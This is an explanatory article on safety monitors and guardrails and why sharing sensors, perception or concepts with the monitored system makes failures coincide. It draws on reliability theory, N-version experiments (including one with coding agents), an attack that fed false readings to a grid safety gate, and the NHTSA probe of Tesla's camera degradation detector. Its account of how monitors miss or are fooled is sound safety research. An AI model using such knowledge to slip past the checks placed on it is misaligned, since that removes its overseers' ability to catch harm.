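# Can a safety monitor be independent if it shares the system's inputs and concepts?

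## What a safety monitor is and what it would mean for it to be independent

A safety monitor is a component that watches another system and can block it, stop it or raise an alarm when that system is about to do harm. Aircraft, industrial robots and self-driving cars have monitors. So do many products built on language models, where a monitor that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions is usually called a guardrail. Engineers add a monitor so that something still works when the system fails, which is why they want it to be independent of the system. But "independent" can mean several things, and a monitor can be independent in most of these senses and still fail at the same moments as the system.

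A warehouse robot carries goods across a floor where people also walk. Its cameras feed a perception model, a learned component that turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings, such as objects and distances. A planner uses this description to choose a path, and the motors follow it. The robot also has a stop function, which only measures the distance to whatever is ahead and cuts the drive when that distance gets close to what the robot needs for braking. The cameras, perception model and planner make up the system, and the stop function is the monitor. Failing to stop the robot when it heads for a person is a miss, and halting it in an empty aisle is a false alarm.

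ABB sells mobile robots much like this one, with safety laser scanners and a separate safety controller. The zone that the scanners guard changes with the vehicle's speed and load. Another manufacturer, MiR, warns in its *General safety precautions* that the laser scanners are the only safety-rated sensors on its robot. The robot's 3D cameras and proximity sensors may also detect an obstacle.

### The doer and the checker

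Engineers call this arrangement doer/checker or commander/monitor, and the general term in control engineering is runtime assurance. Mehmed, Steiner and Čaušević describe a typical version for an automated car in *Formal Verification of an Approach for Systematic False Positive Mitigation*. The commander cleans the sensor data, fuses it into one picture, calculates the free space and plans a trajectory. The monitor does its own cleaning, fusing and free-space calculation with simpler components. A final check passes the commander's trajectory to the steering and brakes only if it lies entirely inside the free space the monitor calculated.

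An influential precursor is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed for control systems. It runs a sophisticated controller alongside a simple one. As Chow, Richmond and colleagues explain in *Certified Control*, the designer identifies a recovery region, which is the set of all states from which the simple controller can always bring the machine back to safety. The system switches to the simple controller at the edge of that region. For the warehouse robot, the recovery region is every combination of speed and distance at which braking still prevents a collision. *Certified Control* also gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex, highly optimised flight controller together with a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747.

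A small safety monitor is attractive largely because it costs less to verify. Chow and colleagues put NASA's flight software at over $1,000 per line of code, against $10 to $50 for ordinary software, and that is without mathematical proof. Researchers did prove one operating-system kernel of about 10,000 lines correct, but the proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took 25 to 30 person-years. Such methods can't verify a large perception network, partly because of its size and partly because nobody can write down exactly what its correct output would be, which is why developers trained it instead of programming it. A stop function that compares two distances is small, and its correct output is easy to specify. If safety depends only on that small part, which Chow and colleagues call the trusted base, proof becomes practical and the rest of the robot can contain faults without making it unsafe.

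Engineers also expect a simple checker to have different faults from the thing it checks. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, trace much of the trust in checkers to this belief. Verifying a result usually takes less work than producing it, and often uses a different method, so it seems plausible that the two programs will not fail together. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, analyse the most ambitious form of the idea, in which one channel is complex and presumed faulty, while the other is so simple and thoroughly analysed that it can plausibly be claimed to be perfect.

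Independence could have a further benefit for learned systems. A developer may retrain a neural network every few weeks, far faster than anyone could repeat a full safety assessment. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes the hope that the safety case, the structured argument that the product is safe enough, can rest on the monitor, so that developers can replace the learned part without making the argument again. The paper calls this separation. It also warns that a widely used way of certifying such monitors violates the conditions for separation.

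### From the world to the decision

All of this concerns the monitor's own code, but even a flawless program gives wrong answers when its input is wrong. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) reports that existing statements of the runtime-assurance guarantee assume that the monitor's estimate of the situation is either exact or wrong only at random. An error that the monitor inherits from the system is not random, so those statements don't cover it.

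The chain from a person stepping into the aisle to the robot's motors shows how a monitor might inherit an error from the robot. A sensor turns light from the person into pixels. The perception model turns the pixels into a representation, the internal numbers (activations, embeddings) that encode what a neural network has extracted from its input. It then uses the representation to produce a description in the concepts available to it, for example "person, two metres ahead, moving left". A system's ontology is the full set of categories and relations it can use to describe the world, so a robot whose ontology contains only people, shelves and vehicles has no correct label for a dog. The planner turns the description into a decision.

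A monitor can take its input at any link of this chain, and it shares with the system whatever lies before that link. A stop function with its own laser scanner senses the surroundings directly. Engineers could instead feed it the camera images, in which case a dirty lens affects both, or the perception model's list of objects. If it checks the planned path against that list and the perception model has left the person off, the check works as designed but finds nothing in the way, and the robot drives on.

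Chow and colleagues give a good reason for attaching a monitor so late in the chain. They want a monitor to be verifiable, to intervene only when there is real danger, and to prevent accidents across a wide range of ordinary conditions, and they argue that a conventional monitor cannot do all three at once. Telling real danger from harmless clutter takes sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. Automatic emergency braking, which uses radar, is simple but may brake too late to avoid a crash. A monitor that uses the car's full perception performs much better, but that perception then becomes part of the trusted base, and the safety argument has to show that the component that made the monitor necessary can be trusted.

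A safety monitor can calculate correctly and still fail because it shares the system's inputs. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated an electricity grid in which a software agent asks to release more solar power and a gate calculates whether the voltage would stay within limits. The gate uses the physics of power flow and has no learned parts, but it starts from the same estimate of the grid's state as the agent. When an attacker fed carefully chosen false readings into that estimate, the gate approved 95% of the unsafe requests, even though its arithmetic was sound. A second gate that also used customers' electricity meters, which the attacker could not alter, approved 3.1% of the unsafe requests but also rejected 22% of the safe ones. Attacks designed against this second gate got 20% through, even after Xia had closed one loophole. These are close to worst-case figures,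 since the attacker knew the grid model and every request was deliberately set near the voltage limit.

Starting from the world does not remove every connection either. MiR warns that its robot cannot reliably detect floor voids such as descending staircases and loading docks. If the perception model and the stop function both define an obstacle as something that stands on the floor, both will treat a descending staircase as open floor, even if they have separate sensors and code. They share this failure because their designers started from the same idea of a hazard.

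### Four meanings of "independent"

Much of the confusion about monitors comes from using "independence" to mean separate hardware and software, separate teams, different designs, or failures that do not coincide.

Separate hardware and software means that neither component can disturb the other. If the planner crashes or fills up its memory, the stop function keeps running on its own processor. Mehmed and colleagues divide their car into fault-containment regions so that a fault inside one region does not spread to the rest. They also assume that the regions fail independently of each other, a much stronger claim that they do not set out to demonstrate. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) map the dependencies between functions in a self-driving car, and call two functions independent if no path on the map leads from one to the other. Lane detection and obstacle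 detection are independent by that definition, even though both use the same sensor inputs. The definition helps trace how a fault in one function reaches another, but a single blinded camera could still spoil both. Separate units can also fail from the same cause when they share a design. The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost in 1996, carried two navigation units with identical hardware and software, and the same numeric overflow shut down the backup and then the active unit.

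Independence between people depends on teams and incentives. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman imagines an assessor whose boss, the head of engineering, gets a large bonus if the robotaxi launches on time. The car-industry standard ISO 26262 grades independence by whether the reviewer is a different person, on a different team, or in a different department. Koopman's definition requires technical competence and no substantial incentive to reach a particular verdict. This kind of independence makes it more likely that somebody reports a known weakness, but it doesn't directly affect what a laser scanner can detect.

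Designing the stop function differently from the planner is supposed to keep the same mistake from appearing in both. The stop function might use a laser where the planner uses cameras, and hand-written geometry where the planner uses a neural network. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, in *Modelling software design diversity*, review the long experience with this approach in software and find clear evidence of some gain over a single version, but no agreement on how large the gain is. They also stress that any particular system is hard to evaluate.

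A safety argument needs failure independence, which means that the monitor is no more likely to miss a problem when the system fails than at other times. This is a claim about when failures happen, so inspecting the wiring, staff or source code is not enough to establish it.

The warehouse robot's stop function can be independent in every other respect and still fail along with the main system. Suppose it has its own processor, power supply and laser scanner, and another company, with no stake in the delivery date, built it using conventional code and no learned parts. Both systems can still miss a glass partition at the end of an aisle. A camera image of clean glass mostly shows what lies behind it, so the perception model classifies the area as open floor and the planner drives on. The scanner's beam largely passes through the glass or bounces off at an angle, so the stop function also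 measures a clear path. Both sensors depend on light coming back from a surface. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which two components fail because of one shared event or defect. When the two also fail in the same way, as here, engineers call it a common-mode failure. MiR lists glass and reflective walls among the things its robot cannot reliably detect, and tells customers to install physical barriers or other obstacles that the safety system can detect.

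### Coverage

A monitor's coverage measures how much it helps. Coverage is the share of the system's dangerous failures that the monitor catches. People easily confuse it with accuracy, the share of all cases in which the monitor gives the right answer. The following invented counts are for 10,000 movements that the robot's planner proposes in a month.

| Proposed movement | Monitor stops it | Monitor lets it through | Total |
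|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Would cause harm | 50 | 50 (misses) | 100 |
| Harmless | 50 (false alarms) | 9,850 | 9,900 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The monitor is right in 50 + 9,850 = 9,900 cases, so its accuracy is 99%. Its coverage is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Accuracy is not very informative here because nearly all the movements are harmless. An unplugged stop function would also be right in 9,900 cases, but its coverage would be zero.

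Now suppose that the supplier had tested the stop function alone, against boxes, racks and dummies, and that it missed one obstacle in a hundred. If failure independence held and those obstacles were typical of the warehouse, we would expect it to miss about one of the planner's hundred dangerous failures. In the table, it misses fifty. This could happen even if the supplier tested carefully, because the planner handles boxes and racks by itself, so the failures left for the monitor to catch disproportionately involve glass partitions.

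A monitor's coverage therefore depends on the system it checks as well as on the monitor itself. Popov and Strigini state formally that coverage is undefined until one specifies that system, or a range of possible systems, because the system determines which cases reach the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, observed this dependence in a driving simulator. They paired a neural-network driver with a monitor that had its own laser sensor (a lidar) and no learned parts, and tested the driver at five stages of training on the same 2,400 scenarios. For each crash, they replayed the run with the monitor's emergency brake enabled during the last two seconds, and they counted how many crashes it prevented.

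Between the second and the fifth stage, in the lightest traffic, the driver's own crash rate fell from 0.50 to 0.29 per kilometre. The monitor's coverage also fell, from 0.76 to 0.57, although the monitor had not changed. The car as a whole became no safer, with 0.120 crashes per kilometre before and 0.125 after. With twice as many vehicles on the road, the better driver caused 26% fewer crashes by itself but 18% more when paired with the monitor. Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and make no claim about how common it is. Their simulated car also crashed far too often to resemble a real product. Still, the result suggests that developers can't assess a monitor once and then retrain the system freely, because coverage measured with an earlier driver may be too optimistic for a later one.

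A monitor and its system may share sensors, a perception model or the representation inside it, the concepts they use to describe danger, context (all the text and other data that a language model reads before it answers or acts), or training. Sharing any of these can make the monitor miss the cases in which the system fails, and the monitor and system in a single product may share several. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists sensors and internal states among the things that monitors and planners may share, along with clocks and the authority to act, which are easier to overlook.

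## Why two failure rates cannot simply be multiplied

Suppose that the warehouse robot's planner makes a dangerous mistake in one situation in a thousand, and that the stop function would miss the danger in one situation in a thousand. A collision requires both to fail. Multiplying the two rates gives one collision in a million situations, which is correct only if failure independence holds. If it doesn't, the true rate can be tens or hundreds of times higher, and you can't detect this from either component's own failure rate.

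### How large the error can be

Call p₁ the probability that the system fails in a randomly chosen situation, and p₂ the probability that the monitor would miss a danger there. The probability that both fail is exactly

P(both) = p₁p₂ + φ √( p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂) )

The first term is the simple product. In the second term, φ (phi) is the correlation between the two failure records, with each failure written as a 1 and each success as a 0. This correlation is the difference between P(both) and p₁p₂, divided by the square root in the formula, so the equation just rearranges the definition. It holds for any two components, whatever causes their failures. φ is zero under failure independence, positive when failures coincide more often than they would under independence, and negative when they coincide less often.

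When failures are rare, even a correlation that looks negligible can make the joint failure rate much higher than the product of the two rates. If both rates are one in a thousand, a correlation (φ) of 0.01 raises the joint failure rate from 1 to about 11 in a million. If both are one in ten thousand, the same correlation makes the joint failure rate about a hundred times the product.

φ also has a ceiling below 1 whenever the two rates differ. If the planner fails in one situation in 10,000 and the stop function in one in 100, φ cannot exceed about 0.1, and at that value the stop function misses every one of the planner's failures. An engineer who took a correlation of 0.1 for weak dependence could be looking at a monitor with zero coverage.

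Reliability engineers often use a simpler number, the beta factor (β), which is the share of a component's failures whose cause also disables its duplicate. If each of two identical pumps fails with probability p, both fail with a probability of about βp + ((1 − β)p)², where the first term covers shared causes and the second covers coincidence. With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, shared causes produce a double failure once in 10,000 demands, and coincidence produces one less than once in a million. Reducing the pumps' independent failures would barely lower the rate of double failures. For two components that fail rarely and equally often, β and φ are nearly equal.

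The beta factor suits duplicated hardware, but a planner and a stop function are not duplicates. A single number also doesn't show where their failures coincide. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, raised this objection to an earlier model of redundant software. They doubted that one correlation coefficient could describe programs whose chance of failing together probably varies from input to input.

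### Uneven difficulty is enough

Eckhardt and Lee gave every situation its own difficulty instead. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write to the same requirements. The difficulty θ(x) is the probability that a program drawn at random from this population fails in situation x. Now draw two programs, with no contact between the teams. In any particular situation they fail independently, so the chance that both fail there is θ(x)². But the situation is also drawn at random, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ(x)² over all situations:

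P(both) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

E is the average and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs between situations. E[θ]² is the product of the two failure rates. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every situation that occurs is equally difficult. Two teams can therefore do everything right, share nothing except the task, and still produce programs that fail together more often than the product of their failure rates.

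For example, suppose 90% of the robot's situations are easy, with θ = 0.001, and 10% are hard, with θ = 0.1. The average failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0109, and its square is about 0.000119. The actual joint failure rate is 0.9 × 0.001² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.001001, about 8.4 times as high. It is higher because one program's failure raises the chance that the situation is hard from 10% to 92%, so the second program is probably facing a hard situation too.

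The effect depends on how unevenly difficulty is spread across demands, and it can be large even when failure rates are low. If versions failed on 10% of every kind of demand, their failures would be independent. Littlewood and colleagues construct a small example in which every version handles 99% of demands correctly and all failures occur in the remaining 1%. A version fails on 0.58% of demands, and both versions in a pair fail on 0.37%, about 110 times the product of their separate failure rates.

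Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs a majority vote would need to bring the failure rate below one in a billion. They assumed a pattern of difficulty that they thought reasonable, with an average failure rate of 2 in 10,000. Under their model, the vote would need seventeen programs, rather than the five needed if failures were independent. In situations where more than half of all possible programs fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

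In *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) model driving as normal conditions interrupted by brief hazards, during which a serious failure is typically much more likely. To estimate how often hazards occur and how long they last, they extracted more than 16,000 of them from drone recordings of German motorways. They acknowledge that the hazards a perception system initially overlooks may be a different and harder category, but they leave this possibility out of the model. This omission is important for a monitor because it has to catch the hazards that the perception system overlooks.

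Eckhardt and Lee's result is an average over all the pairs that could have been built. A particular pair may do better, and two programs whose faults lie in separate situations never fail together. But nobody can estimate θ(x) from a finished product, because that would take many programs written for the same task. The model also treats both programs as draws from one population, which poorly describes a planner and a stop function that engineers made different on purpose.

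### What different designs can gain

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed that restriction. They gave each method of development its own difficulty function, so that a situation can be hard for one design and easy for another. With θ_A for the system and θ_B for the monitor, the formula becomes

P(both) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

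A covariance now replaces the variance. It is positive if the same situations tend to be hard for both designs, and negative if the situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the probability that both designs fail together is lower than the product of their failure rates.

As in the earlier example, a tenth of situations are hard for the planner and a tenth are hard for the stop function. Only the overlap between these two groups changes from row to row, which shows the range of results. The stop function fails in 1.09% of all situations in every row.

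| Share of the planner's hard situations that are also hard for the stop function | Both fail, per million situations | Joint failure relative to the product | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 1,001 | 8.4 | 90.8% |
| Half | 511 | 4.3 | 95.3% |
| One in ten | 119 | 1.0 | 98.9% |
| None | 21 | 0.18 | 99.8% |

Testing the stop function alone would not distinguish these four cases, although the number of collisions differs by a factor of almost fifty. The failures are independent only in the third row, where they overlap as often as expected by chance. Using separate teams and separate code gives no particular reason to expect that amount of overlap.

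The bottom row is hard to achieve and even harder to demonstrate. Littlewood and colleagues cite one experiment that found a negative correlation, in which researchers had seeded errors in programs, but they call it rather contrived. Detecting the correlation took 13 programs of one kind and 29 of another, more than any commercial project would have. They see no way at present to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real application. They still think forcing designs to differ is better than leaving the differences to chance, if the methods are about equally good. A stop function built by an unusual but inferior method could fail so often that the pair is less reliable than two conventional designs.

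### What happened when people tried it

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities write the same program from one specification, without discussing it with each other. The program uses 15 mostly geometric conditions to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a reference program.

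The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

A reliable component can be a poor backup, as one pair of versions in the published counts shows. Version 8, from the University of Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Version 20, from the University of California at Irvine, failed on 936, including all 323 that version 8 failed. If the failures were independent, the expected overlap would be less than one test. Version 20 was right on 99.9% of all tests, yet as a backup for version 8 it would have been wrong every time it was needed. Version 8, as a backup for version 20, would have been right on 65% of the tests that version 20 got wrong. φ is about 0.59 whichever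 version is the backup, which is the highest value these two failure rates allow.

Some of the shared mistakes are understandable. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. When checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled an angle of zero but forgot about 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson do not blame the specification, since an earlier experiment had already helped to debug it. They found that about half of the faults involved two or more programs, and that the most experienced real-time programmer had made several of the same mistakes as others.

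Knight and Leveson limited their finding to the one application they had tested. They said that redundancy might still work but could be less reliable than the theory predicted. Engineers have nonetheless often cited the experiment as a reason not to bother with diverse software. Littlewood and colleagues point out that triples of versions, deciding by vote, were on average ten times as reliable as single versions, a result that accounts of the experiment tend to omit. But some triples were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

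Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 23 models in five coding tools and asked for versions in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and went on to the million-test run. At least two programs failed together on 429 of those million tests, against 115 expected.

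Changing the vendor or the programming language did not reliably prevent programs from failing on the same tests. Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs of programs that failed on exactly the same tests, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different coding tools. The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form a triangle with an angle wider than 90 degrees. The models behind these tools had different makers but probably learned from much of the same text. Language models used as judges also make correlated errors.

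Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and let each group decide by majority. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting therefore helped even though the programs did not fail independently, and coding agents can produce the extra versions easily. However, independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have averaged about 0.3 failures per group, so multiplying the rates would have underestimated failures by a factor of more than 400. At least one group in twenty still failed on 419 tests, as one would expect if two members shared a bug and outvoted the third.

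The experiment used a single task and one run of each configuration, so the exact numbers will not carry over to other settings. It also weakens the case for relying on diversity alone, because more than half of the 48 programs, including every accepted program from one of the five tools, never failed, and voting could not improve on those.

### Why retraining changes coverage

A safety monitor differs from a voter in that its objection alone is enough to stop the robot. A danger therefore gets through only when both the system and the monitor fail. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, coverage is

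1 − E[θ_A θ_B] / E[θ_A]

The fraction of the system's failures that the monitor misses is its miss rate averaged over those failures, so each kind of situation counts in proportion to how often the system fails in it. Retraining the system changes those proportions, so coverage can rise or fall even if the monitor doesn't change.

The following figures are invented. Suppose the stop function misses 1% of boxes and 90% of glass partitions, and the robot's planner is about to hit one or the other 100 times a month.

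| Version of the planner | Failures at boxes | Failures at glass | Collisions after the monitor acts | Coverage |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 80 | 20 | 18.8 | 81% |
| Retrained, better at boxes | 10 | 20 | 18.1 | 40% |
| Retrained, better at boxes and slightly worse at glass | 10 | 22 | 19.9 | 38% |

The second planner makes 70% fewer dangerous mistakes than the first, but the robot has only 4% fewer collisions, because the stop function would have caught nearly all of the eliminated mistakes anyway. The third planner is also far safer than the first when tested alone, but it makes the robot more dangerous.

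Terrosi and colleagues, whose driving simulator showed both patterns, also calculated what would happen if a manufacturer retrained the driver but reused the monitor's coverage figure from before the retraining. Averaged over four levels of traffic, the calculation predicts 0.107 crashes per kilometre, which is 39% below the simulated car's actual rate of 0.174. False alarms also doubled between the first and last stages of training in the two settings with the most vehicles.

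Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to assess the driver and monitor together after every change. This takes a lot of testing, not least because a good system fails too rarely to provide many cases for measuring coverage. They also ask what would happen if developers used the monitor's alerts to train the driver. This is an obvious step, since each alert marks a possible mistake. But the driver would then learn to avoid the mistakes that the monitor detects, and a growing share of the remaining mistakes would be ones it misses. Terrosi and colleagues did not test this and leave the question for future work.

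### A monitor that might be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a way to multiply by replacing one of the two failure rates with the probability that the system has any faults. Their argument came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, which has two protection systems, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary one contains about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody thought it plausible to claim that it had no faults, and the requirement was that it fail on no more than one demand in a thousand. The secondary one is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer could plausibly claim that its design has no faults and estimate the probability that this claim is wrong.

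Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails on a random demand. For the simple channel, use the probability p_B that it is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. If the simple channel is perfect, the pair never fails. A joint failure therefore requires that the complex channel fails now and that the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, which is that an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Even so,

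P(both) ≤ p_A × p_B

The complex channel's failure rate can be multiplied by the probability that the simple channel is imperfect, because imperfection is a property of the design and does not change from one demand to the next. A failure of the complex channel suggests that the demand is hard, but it gives no evidence about whether the simple channel has a fault. The covariance disappears because the formula no longer contains a failure rate for the simple channel that varies with difficulty.

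This standard is demanding, because a channel with one obscure flaw counts as useless even if the flaw would cause a failure only once in a century. A single failure in assurance testing disproves the claim of perfection, and Littlewood and Rushby say that engineers must then replace the whole channel. They consider values of p_B between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple software backed by strong evidence. They also require that the two channels share very little mechanism, since a complicated switch between them could fail on its own.

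A further difficulty is that p_A and p_B are themselves uncertain. An assessor who sees the complex channel fail in testing may begin to wonder whether the developers misunderstood the requirements, and that doubt applies to both channels. Littlewood and Rushby put all such shared doubts into one number, C, and treat a common fault as certain to defeat both channels. With P_A and P_B as the assessor's estimates of the two probabilities, the bound becomes

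P(both) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B

The suggested values are 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for P_A and 1 in 100 for P_B, which give a total of about 2 in 100,000, half of it from C. C plays much the same role as the beta factor, and British nuclear guidance recommends against claiming a common-cause figure below 1 in 100,000.

Later papers loosen two parts of the argument. In *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) return to the assessor whose beliefs about the two channels are connected. Their rule for such cases, as reported by Littlewood and Rushby, is to multiply the claims and add the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that p_A is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure of the same for p_B, can be 85% sure that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and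 colleagues require only a "quasi-perfect" channel instead of a perfect one.

A mathematical proof does not establish that a safety monitor is perfect in the sense the bound requires, although the argument seems well suited to a small, verified monitor. Littlewood and Rushby point out that a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may be wrong. For the warehouse robot, the proof might show that the stop function cuts the drive whenever the measured distance falls below the braking distance, but it cannot show that the measured distance is correct. If the robot mismeasures the distance to a glass partition, it can drive into the glass even though the proof is valid.

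Misleading inputs that both channels share count toward C, and better code cannot reduce their contribution. Suppose the planner fails once in 1,000 situations, and one in ten of those failures starts with a reading that also misleads the stop function. C is then at least 10 in 100,000. With a 1 in 100 chance that the stop function's code is imperfect, the bound on joint failure is about 11 in 100,000. If engineers proved the code flawless, the bound would drop only to 10 in 100,000.

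Littlewood and Rushby mention two Airbus incidents that show how such problems arise. In one, an A330 had an accident near Learmonth, Australia, in 2008 because a poor spike-filtering algorithm mishandled data on the angle at which the wing met the air. That software had no diverse backup, and they take the accident as a warning that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in otherwise diverse designs.

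In the other incident, the monitor had correct data but its warning was blocked. In 2005, two engines of an A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was sending correct commands to move the fuel, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit measured the fuel levels and could generate a low-fuel warning. However, the aircraft's warning computer was designed to ignore that unit unless both fuel-control computers had failed, perhaps to avoid false alarms. Proving that the separate unit worked as specified would not have helped, and the investigators recommended letting it trigger the warning in all cases.

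Giving the stop function its own sensors and its own perception would remove many shared errors from C. But if that perception depends on a large neural network, nobody can plausibly call the monitor perfect, so the simple bound no longer applies. The calculation must then use Littlewood and Miller's formula again, which requires measuring a covariance.

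## Monitors that share the system's sensors

Sensors are a natural place to look for that covariance, because the system and the monitor base all their calculations on what their sensors record. If both use the same camera, and it records the same image whether or not there is an obstacle, neither can detect the obstacle, however good its software is. More often, the distributions of images from scenes with and without an obstacle overlap only partly. A standard result in statistics then gives the exact limit on how well any software can tell the two kinds of scene apart.

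### The information limit

Suppose the warehouse robot's camera points down an aisle that is either open or blocked by a glass partition. Open aisles produce a range of images, some more often than others, and glass partitions produce another range. Call these two probability distributions P₀ (open) and P₁ (glass). Any detector amounts to a choice of which images set off the alarm. Call that set of images A. The false-alarm rate is P₀(A), the probability that an open aisle produces an image in A, and the miss rate is 1 − P₁(A). Adding them gives

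miss rate + false-alarm rate = 1 − (P₁(A) − P₀(A))

The total variation distance, written TV(P₀, P₁), is the largest difference between the two probabilities that any choice of A can produce. It is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if no image could come from both. The difference in the formula can therefore never exceed TV, which means that for every detector

miss rate + false-alarm rate ≥ 1 − TV(P₀, P₁)

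If TV is 0.3 and the monitor may raise false alarms in at most 1% of open aisles, it must miss at least 1 − 0.3 − 0.01 = 69% of the glass partitions.

Sharpening the image or running it through a large neural network first does not raise the limit on how well an alarm can tell situations apart. Each set of outputs corresponds to the set of original images that the software turns into those outputs, so any alarm based on the outputs could be matched by one based on the images. A better network can only bring the alarm closer to the limit.

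The following invented figures have a TV of 0.3.

| What the image shows | Open aisle | Glass partition |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear view down the aisle | 90% | 60% |
| Faint streak of light | 9% | 19% |
| Visible edge or frame | 1% | 21% |

A detector that responds to both streaks and edges misses 60% of the partitions and gives false alarms in 10% of open aisles. These rates add up to 70%, the minimum, so a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate must miss at least 69% of the partitions. One that responds only to edges has a 1% false-alarm rate but misses 79%, so real performance can be worse than the limit.

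A monitor that shares the planner's camera does worse than these figures suggest, because the planner has already stopped for the glass partitions that are easiest to detect, and the rest look most like an open aisle. Suppose the planner stops whenever it detects an edge. Of every 100 glass partitions, it drives on towards 79, and only 19 of those show a streak. A monitor that stops the robot at every streak then has a coverage of 19/79, or 24%, and it also stops the robot in about 9% of the open aisles that the planner accepts. Among the images that the planner accepts, TV falls to about 0.15.

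The limit applies to the monitor's whole input, so adding a few seconds of video or a map that marks the partitions may raise TV. Ten frames of the same clean glass in the same light add little because they are nearly identical. The limit does not imply that sharing a camera always hurts. If the planner overlooks a box that is plainly visible, a second perception network might find it in the same image.

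### Recognising a blinded camera

A monitor that can't detect a hazard in an image may still be able to detect that the image is bad. When low sun fills the lens, a picture of a stopped lorry can be almost identical to one of an empty road, so TV is near 0 for the question "is something ahead?" But both pictures look very different from one taken in good light, so TV can be near 1 for the question "is this camera blinded?" The monitor can then slow the vehicle or call the driver without identifying what is on the road.

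This approach is useful, but it does not get around the limit. A monitor that stops the vehicle in all glare has a miss rate of 0 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in those conditions, because it stops for empty roads as well as for lorries, so the two rates still sum to 1. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often glare occurs and how disruptive or dangerous stopping is. A warehouse robot can wait until somebody cleans the lens, but a car can't safely stop on a motorway each time the sun is low. The car's designers therefore have a reason to reserve the alarm for the worst images, and it may then come too late.

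Some dangerous images also look fine. Thin fog can hide a grey car a hundred metres ahead while the lane markings near the bonnet stay sharp. If the glass in front of the camera is clean, the rest of the image is clear and a blindness detector would not raise an alarm.

### Tesla's degradation detector

Tesla has tried this approach on public roads. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes while a human driver supervises. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the technology in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). FSD relies exclusively on cameras. When Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, it added a monitor for the cameras, called a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

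The investigation NHTSA opened in October 2024 covered four crashes and about 2.4 million vehicles. By March 2026 it covered about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another. NHTSA then moved to an engineering analysis, which KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

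In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the detector failed to recognise common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's answers. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, and the detector had warned late or not at all. A monitor should prevent these two failures from coinciding, since the driver most needs the warning when FSD has lost the vehicle ahead.

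Tesla began developing an improved detector in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. It later estimated that the update, had it been on the cars, may have affected three of the nine crashes. This suggests that in those three the camera images contained evidence of poor visibility that the original detector failed to use, so better software could help without new sensors. In the other six, either the images lacked this evidence or the new detector also misses it, and the published documents do not show which. Even in the first three, the update might not have prevented the crash, because a driver who gets a warning still has to react in time.

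Nobody can calculate the detector's coverage from these nine misses, because there is no published count of the times it warned a driver early enough to avoid a crash. The true number of misses may be higher, since NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting and is examining six more incidents. NHTSA is concerned about both the original detector and the updated one, but it has not concluded that the cars are defective.

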